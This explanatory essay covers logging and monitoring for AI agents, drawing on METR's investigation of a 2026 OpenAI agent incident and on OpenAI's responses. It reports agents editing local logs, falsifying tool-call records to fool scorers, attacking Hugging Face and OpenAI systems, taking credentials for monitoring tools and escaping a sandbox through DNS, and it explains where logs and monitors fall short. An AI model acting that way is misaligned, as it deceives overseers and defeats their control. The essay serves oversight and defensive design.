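A log is independent if the agent doesn't control the system that writes it. The agent's final answer is the least independent part of a trajectory, because the agent composes it. A log file inside the sandbox is little better if the agent can edit it. A scaffold or network gateway outside the sandbox can keep a record that the agent can't reach unless it escapes the sandbox.

In July, this separation protected the stored transcripts from one kind of tampering. Agents found log files of their own actions inside their containers and often edited them. The edits did not affect the transcripts METR read, because a separate system had recorded those. The agents usually suspected this, but some edited the local files anyway in case it helped.

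An agent can falsify a log that it can't reach if it can influence the machine that supplies the log's contents. The recorder often stores a report of an action's result without observing the action itself, so a false report becomes a false entry. A network gateway is more reliable because it carries the traffic that it records. Monitoring in the operating system's kernel, as in AgentSight, gives a similarly direct view of a host, but only while the agent doesn't control that host. An agent that controls the host is in the same position as James Anderson's clandestine user.

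An independent log can still be incomplete. For example, a gateway does not record file changes that an agent makes without using the network, however well the developer protects the gateway.

### Tamper evidence

A log is tamper-evident if people can detect later changes to it. Append-only storage is meant to prevent such changes. It accepts new entries but refuses requests to alter or delete old ones. It could have preserved much of the history that the container resets erased, if the entries had reached it before the resets. But an administrator can often lift the restriction, so a developer also needs a way to detect when this happens.

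Linked hashes provide one. Software computes the hash of each entry from the entry's text and the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and the double bar means that the software joins the two pieces end to end. The table shows three entries from the backup run, with invented four-character hashes:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
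| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Edited script to copy accounts, mail, orders | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Ran backup, no error | 7c1e | b290 |
| 3 | Ran check, PASS | b290 | 4fd8 |

Suppose someone adds `audit` to entry 1, so that the agent appears to have copied all four folders. The new text has a different hash, say e35a, which doesn't match the 7c1e stored in entry 2. The person can replace that value and recompute the rest of the chain, but then the final hash changes too, perhaps to 91c7. Anyone who kept a copy of the original final hash, 4fd8, elsewhere can see that the log has changed, but without that copy the rewritten chain looks valid.

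The outside copy would also reveal that someone had deleted entry 3. The chain alone would not, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. However, the copy protects only entries written before it was made. If a system sends its latest hash to an outside server once an hour, an intruder who controls the log can rewrite up to an hour of entries. Real hashes also have to be much longer than the four-character ones in the table, which have only 65,536 possible values. A forger could find a false text with the right hash by trial and error. Common hash functions produce 256 bits, which makes this infeasible.

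A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If entry 1 had listed four copied folders from the start, when the script copied only three, every hash would still match. The chain also can't reveal an action that was never logged.

*The agents used better integrity primitives*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends combining hash chains with digital signatures. The program that carries out tool calls would run outside the agent's reach and sign each record with a key that the agent doesn't hold. Nobody without the key could then forge a record from that program. But a signature shows only which key signed the record, so the program could still receive a false report and sign it without detecting the error.

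The essay's title refers to the July agents, some of which began signing their messages on 13 July after one agent accidentally impersonated another. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. The comparison makes the agents look better than they were, since 429 is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 63,000 ordinary messages on the board, and the essay mentions an agent that acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

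### False entries in the July transcripts

METR found falsified tool-call records, which did not match what had really happened, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7 per cent). Every case it found was small and easy to recognise as a test. The agents' written reasons were about fooling the automated scorer they expected, and METR found no transcript in which an agent had falsified many records for a larger purpose.

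The cases may look small partly because small, obvious ones are the easiest to find. METR accepts that it could have missed subtler falsification, but thinks agents are unlikely to have got much further, because it would then have expected to see some attempts of intermediate sophistication. That argument is reasonable given that the agents shared most of their discoveries on a board, though METR didn't search the board thoroughly for claims of greater success.

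OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, gives a different impression. It acknowledges that the models tried to tamper with their records, but says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". *The agents used better integrity primitives* claims that this has been "proved false". METR doesn't claim this. It hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming it was outside METR's agreed task.

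The two findings are compatible if OpenAI meant that no agent changed an entry after the system stored it. METR found no successful change of that kind either. The records it identified were already false when the system stored them, so a hash chain over those transcripts would not have detected the problem.

They are also compatible if OpenAI was referring to other records. OpenAI's version of the test had no scorer that read transcripts, and its misalignment monitors weren't active in these evaluations, so there may have been no grader or monitor for the false entries to mislead. In that case, the statement would be true but would offer little reassurance about a monitor that did read the transcripts.

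The conflict is real if "affected" includes false content and OpenAI's graders or monitors would normally read the same transcripts as METR. METR guesses that a scorer checking how agents got their answers would have used those transcripts. A week before both reports appeared, METR sent OpenAI a draft revised in light of the falsified records, so OpenAI probably did not overlook the finding. OpenAI could settle the question by saying which logs it meant and whether it considers a log affected if it contains a false entry.

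### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take one person about 65 years of full-time work.

METR therefore left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. METR says an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without them, but that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

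An early search for deception also missed the falsified records. METR later came across examples and ran a dedicated search, which found the 96 transcripts but missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. METR expects the true share to be somewhat above 7 per cent. The total would be 120 transcripts, or about 9 per cent, if the search caught 80 per cent of those affected, and 192, or about 15 per cent, if it caught half.

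GPT-5.6 Sol was also a questionable choice of reader because it ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent's harmless-sounding label for the change was deceptive. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident it would have detected them. A second reading by an unrelated model would have reduced this risk.

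The selection of transcripts was another weakness, at least at first. OpenAI initially supplied about 285, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, METR tried to trace 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face to the agents that wrote them and succeeded with only three. OpenAI then tried to trace a larger sample and estimated that the set covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for use of the message board, including some they already had. METR learned of the falsified records only on this third visit.

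*The agents used better integrity primitives* criticises the terms of METR's access. METR had to rely on the data that OpenAI shared, and it couldn't run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. The essay argues that neither report can prove that its transcripts are complete and unaltered. METR concedes much of this. It relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts, though it saw no sign that anyone had. But the essay goes too far when it says that none of this can be verified, because the traced messages are evidence of completeness and had already exposed the gaps in the first set of transcripts.

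The scope was narrow as well. METR agreed to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, dates OpenAI had chosen. This left out the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour. In July, METR had listed the last two as topics for such investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth.

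Some readers argued that an investigation on these terms shouldn't be called independent. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that it noted in the report any removal that mattered to its conclusions, and that it took no payment apart from the credits. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

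### Comparing the agent's log with other logs

Investigators can test a doubtful record by comparing it with what other systems recorded about the same events. Suppose that a company asks an agent to update a weather chart. The agent's log shows one download, but the network log shows two connections. The investigator collects four records:

| Record | Written by | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's trajectory | Scaffold | One call at 14:05:10 to download `weather.csv`, successful |
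| Network log | Gateway outside the sandbox | Connections to the weather service at 14:05:10 and 14:05:40 |
| Service log | Weather service | Two requests for `weather.csv`, the first cut off, the second complete |
| Host log | Operating system | One download program, running from 14:05:10 to 14:05:43 |

The connection at 14:05:40 has no matching tool call. The service log shows a second request for the same file, and the host log shows that the same program was running throughout. The investigator checks the program's settings and finds that it retries 30 seconds after a broken connection. The agent made one call, the program retried by itself, and the scaffold recorded only the final result. The agent's log was incomplete, but nothing improper had happened.

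The same gap would be more worrying if the second connection had gone to an address unrelated to the chart, or if the host log contained no program that could have made it. The investigator should also look for the opposite mismatch, where a tool call records a download but there is no matching network traffic. The entry may be false, or the program may have used a copy of the file already on the machine.

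Matching records requires accurate clocks and reliable identities. The transcripts that METR received had no times for individual actions, so it estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or one every six seconds on average. A 12-second error spans about two posts, so time alone couldn't show who had written which. The names on the messages didn't prove authorship either. Agents chose their own names, and *The agents used better integrity primitives* notes that the board didn't authenticate them.

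Keeping several logs adds little protection if one intruder can reach them all, as when they are all on a host that the agent controls. OpenAI and Hugging Face had a stronger check because each company kept its own records. OpenAI reports that both investigations turned up the same account on an outside storage service, as well as the stolen credentials.

OpenAI now plans to monitor logins, networks and the systems that manage its clusters to a common standard across its research environments. It is also adding sensors on individual hosts and automated probes that test whether its controls work. Such probes could also measure how complete each log is, by carrying out known, harmless actions and counting how many appear in it. If a log recorded all of 200 such actions, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that it captures at least 98.5 per cent of similar actions.

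In the backup case, a host log of file access would show that the script opened files in only three of the four folders. Even if the trace contained no arguments or results, an investigator could tell from this log that the script skipped a folder, but not why.

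## What can debugging and sabotage detection share?

Most records are useful for both debugging and sabotage detection. A host log of file access, for example, would help explain why a backup skipped a folder, whether the cause was a typing error or sabotage. The two tasks differ later, when somebody has to decide which runs to read, how to read them and whom to tell. The table covers the five stages from a run to a response.

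| Stage | What one system can provide | What sabotage detection needs separately | Main cost of the separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record | Capture, storage and replay | Records that neither the agent nor the team running it can change | Slower corrections and deletions |
| Select | Signals such as errors, cost and tasks that nobody solves | A sample of runs that look successful | Reviewers' time |
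| Judge | Software that passes runs to a monitor | Its own instructions, threshold and queue | A second reading of every run |
| Escalate | Paging and ticketing tools | A route that doesn't end with the team running the agent | Extra staff, who know less about the task |
| Respond | Tools for stopping and restarting runs | Authority to stop a run that seems healthy | Lost research time |

### Storing runs costs less than reading them

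Full logs look expensive because an agent's scaffold sends the model the whole history again at every step. If each of $n$ steps adds $k$ tokens, a log that stores every complete input holds

$$k(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens, although the run contains only $kn$. For 100 steps of 1,000 tokens, that is 5.05 million tokens instead of 100,000. A better log stores each piece of text once and rebuilds the inputs when somebody wants to replay the run. If the scaffold shortens the history along the way, the log has to keep the shortened version too, or the replay will give the model a different input.

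The next table assumes ten million such runs, four bytes per token, storage at $20 per terabyte per month, and a monitor that costs $1 per million tokens. The prices are invented, but reading the logs costs so much more than storing them that it would still cost more at other plausible prices.

| Operation | Amount | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Store each piece of text once | 4 terabytes | $80 a month |
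| Store every complete input | 202 terabytes | About $4,000 a month |
| Have a monitor read every run once | 1 trillion tokens | $1 million |

OpenAI's archive is much bigger. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "petabytes of agent activity logs" in a post quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. At the same price, ten petabytes would cost $200,000 a month.

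Privacy is a more serious concern than disk space. Complete logs can contain passwords and customers' records, and the longer a company keeps them, the more a thief can take. One compromise is to let developers debug from a redacted copy and open the full one only for a named investigation. Ezell and colleagues suggest something similar for incident reports, which would include redacted logs, with more complete ones available to investigators who ask.

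The full copy also needs protection from the agents. During their July attack on OpenAI's own systems, agents read 956 stored secrets, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert. Depending on what those credentials allowed, an agent might have been able to change the tool's settings or records. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the monitoring tool's credentials in a system that agents' workloads can't reach.

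If neither the agent nor the team running it can change the log, the team can't quickly remove a password logged by mistake. A company can work around this by encrypting each person's data with a separate key and destroying the key when it has to delete the data. The entry stays in place, so checks for tampering still work, but nobody can read it. Since an insider could also destroy a key to hide evidence, a second person should have to approve each key's destruction.

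### Reading runs that look successful

A company with 10,000 runs a day could have people read 100 of the apparently successful ones. At five minutes each, that takes a little over eight hours, which is about a day's work for one full-time reviewer. If the 100 were a random sample of all the runs, the chance of catching any of twenty sabotaged ones would be only 18 per cent, as calculated earlier.

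The reviewer can do better by focusing on agents with dangerous permissions. Suppose that only 1,000 of the daily runs can change production systems, and that all twenty sabotaged runs are among them. Reading 100 of those 1,000 gives an 88 per cent chance of reading at least one sabotaged run. The reviewer would then miss any harm done by agents with fewer permissions, so the sample should also include a few of their runs. Ezell and colleagues apply the same idea to storage, and suggest keeping logs longer when an agent helps with financial decisions, has access to a user's accounts, or views material related to weapons.

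Both jobs can use the same monitoring software, but with different instructions. A sabotage monitor has to look for any harm, including harm to things not mentioned in the task, and check whether the agent's explanations are true. The software therefore has to read every run a second time, which would cost another $1 million in the example above. The company also has to keep the monitor's verdicts on the model's written reasoning out of training, or the model may learn to hide what the monitor looks for.

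The thresholds for review differ even more than the instructions. Suppose a review costs $5. If finding an ordinary fault saves $100, a run is worth reviewing when the chance of a fault is above 5 per cent. If an act of sabotage would cost $1 million, the threshold is 5 in a million. No monitor can estimate probabilities that finely, so reviewers rank runs by how suspicious they look and read as many as they have time for. If both kinds of flag go into one queue, the far more common ordinary faults will take up nearly all of that time.

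After confirming that a model took a bad action, investigators still need to find out why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the model may have acted for benign reasons, and that researchers who looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found such reasons. It calls this kind of investigation "model forensics".

This follow-up can conflict with debugging because a quick repair may destroy the evidence. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that rebuilding its Artifactory service in July also wiped the agents' message board. Investigators could still examine the old service's storage because OpenAI had preserved it before the rebuild. A company that preserves storage before every rebuild has to accept somewhat longer outages.

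### Who receives the alert

An ordinary bug report should go to the team that runs the agent, since that team can fix the problem fastest. A sabotage alert should not stop with that team, which may have a deadline or be used to seeing the agent do strange things. Warnings can also be slow to reach leaders. At OpenAI, staff noticed the message board weeks before the leaders responsible for incidents knew about it.

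A group outside the team running the agent should receive a copy of each serious alert and have the authority to stop the run. The team can explain what happened but shouldn't be able to close the case alone. This will sometimes waste time, because outsiders may need an hour to understand something the team could explain in a minute.

Round-the-clock cover is expensive as well. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least four full-time employees, or five or more allowing for holidays and illness. Having staff on call at home costs less but slows the response.

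### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

Under OpenAI's new rules, debugging and sabotage detection share tools, but possible misalignment gets a separate response. Before the intrusion, the company's reasoning monitors covered many of the training runs for its most advanced models. OpenAI now requires them for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra-class models, it also requires them whenever the model uses tools in any other setting.

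When a monitor finds something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, it pages staff at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would be expected to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false.

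Together, these time limits allow up to an hour between the monitor's finding and a pause. That is a quick response for people, but agents can do a lot in that time. On 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC, and by 05:04 they had posted live production credentials on their message board. If the upload had triggered the first warning, the agents could have been sharing the credentials before anyone received a notification.

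OpenAI is working on a system to end evaluations automatically if staff don't respond, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. It is also developing tools that let staff halt all runs of one type at once. Its planned response protocol will define which behaviour, such as unauthorised coordination between runs, requires escalation and who may approve a restart.

OpenAI says its work since the intrusion has come at "significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. Its account doesn't separate the cost of monitoring from the costs of the training pause or the rebuilt sandboxes, so other companies can't use it to budget for similar rules.

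### The alarm worked and the shutdown failed

The agent that reached the internet during training on 20 September 2026 was supposed to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found that the system for looking up internet addresses (DNS) could still reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. After the chatbot answered a test question with "The capital of France is Paris", the agent sent 18 more questions.

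OpenAI's monitors raised the alert promptly, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed. The table counts from the alert and assumes that staff received a page at once:

| Minutes after the alert | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | A person acknowledges the alert |
| 30 | Deadline for a pause, if the alert is among the most severe and staff can't rule out a real case |
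| About 153 | Somebody stops the run by hand |

OpenAI gives "violations of a critical security boundary" as an example of the most severe kind of alert, and reaching the live internet from a closed environment seems to qualify. If it did, the pause came about two hours late. According to Business Standard, the run did not stop automatically, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Staff may have assumed that the system had not classed the case as serious. In that case, an automatic stop can be worse than none, because people wait for it. Regular drills on live runs would show whether the stop works, but they would interrupt those runs.

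OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring detected it and so made up for the failure to block access. In May, agents had reached the internet from a training environment, and OpenAI took no reported action. In September, it stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

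OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. A team concerned only with debugging might have fixed the DNS gap and continued training, because the training reward already penalised the behaviour. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but treated it as important because it was the first since the security improvements that followed the Hugging Face intrusion.

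### What outside investigators need

Outside investigators depend on what the developer kept, often from before anyone knew that there would be an investigation. Ezell and colleagues drew up a list for agent incidents in 2025. METR outlined the access that investigators might need in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which it published on 28 July 2026, and The Decoder summarises the proposal. The table combines the two:

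| Question | What the developer has to keep or provide | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the agent see and do? | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the scaffold, with times and identifiers | Ezell and colleagues |
| Did a tool contribute? | The tool's state before, during and after use, its errors, and how the agent got access | Ezell and colleagues |
| Did a recent change cause it? | A history of changes to the training data, training methods and scaffold | Ezell and colleagues |
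| Would the agent do it again, or do something worse? | The same model, in a form that investigators can run in similar situations | Both |
| Did training reward the behaviour? | Training data that investigators can search with classifiers | METR |
| What did people know, and how did they respond? | Staff whom investigators can interview | METR |

Activity logs alone can't answer all of these questions. For example, a browser agent's log may contain screenshots of each page but not show that somebody agreed to share data in an earlier session. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining the model to see whether the behaviour disappears. For a large model, that could cost far more than all the other work on the list. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and proposes narrower ones first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

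Investigators may need to run a model that the developer has good reason to lock away. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. It moved the model's stored versions to restricted storage and removed the other copies. This kept the model available for later tests while making it harder to steal or misuse. But METR could not run the model during its August investigation, so it had to judge the agents' motives from transcripts. METR got more transcripts than OpenAI first supplied, and METR (2026) writes that this wider access "greatly strengthened the scientific value" of its report.

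Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that the developer extends when an incident needs investigation. This works only if somebody notices the incident before the records are deleted. Anthropic found its January breach in August and its April breach in late July. A 30-day limit on those transcripts would have erased the evidence of both, and a six-month limit would have preserved only the evidence of the April breach. If a customer has arranged for a developer to store nothing, there may be no evidence at all. Ezell and colleagues suggest strict conditions for such arrangements.

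Courts and prosecutors can order a company to keep the records it still has, but an order cannot restore transcripts the company has already deleted. The Next Web reports that fifteen American states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the intrusion, and that Alabama's attorney general has since sent a subpoena.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial changes to a system, and to support monitoring after it goes on sale. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers of these systems and organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. Once these duties take effect, they should produce records that are useful for finding both accidents and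 sabotage, but a company could comply without ever examining a successful run for signs of deception.

The duties also depend on a system's use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, but an internal coding agent would not normally qualify. The Act also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing on a model before anyone sells it or puts it into service. All three articles would therefore usually not apply to an internal research model like the one behind the July intrusion.

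Article 55 is closer to the July case. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web points out that this duty begins only when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model. Article 55 might still cover part of the incident, because about 5 per cent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. Those agents, however, used a test configuration with reduced safeguards.

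Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to go further and make companies publish agents' traces, including what the engineers asked for. Outsiders could then check a company's account. However, the July traces contain stolen credentials and working attacks, so a company would have to remove much of the material before publishing them. Requiring companies to keep complete traces and show them to an approved investigator would avoid most of that problem.

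### Which should come first?

A company with a limited budget has good reasons to start with broad logging. Developers use the logs every day to make agents more reliable, which justifies the expense. The company can also check stored runs for sabotage long afterwards, perhaps with better methods, but it can't recover a run it didn't log. After July, OpenAI reviewed millions of old runs with monitors it had improved for the purpose.

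The case for providing separately for sabotage detection from the start is that logs are of little use if nobody searches them for signs of sabotage. Anthropic had the transcripts of its April breach for three months before it searched them. Fixing everyday failures also doesn't show a company how much sabotage it is missing, which it can estimate only by planting known cases. And companies will fund debugging anyway because it saves money, whereas a reviewer who reads successful runs may find nothing for months, which makes the job easy to cut when the company needs to save money.

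An invented example shows how the two investments interact. It multiplies the chances of reading a run and recognising the sabotage, as before, by the chance that the log contains the evidence:

| Investment | Evidence in the log | Run read | Recognised when read | Sabotage found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 2% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Full logging | 90% | 2% | 50% | 0.9% |
| A monitor for every run | 30% | 100% | 50% | 15% |
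| Both | 90% | 100% | 50% | 45% |

Full logging triples the share of sabotage found, and reading every run multiplies it by fifty. At the prices assumed earlier, storing ten million runs costs $80 a month, but reading them once costs $1 million. It makes sense to switch on full logging first, because it is cheap and the company can't log runs after they finish. Nearly all of the money set aside for detecting sabotage should then go to reading the runs, since a company that only logs them would still miss more than 99 per cent of the sabotage.
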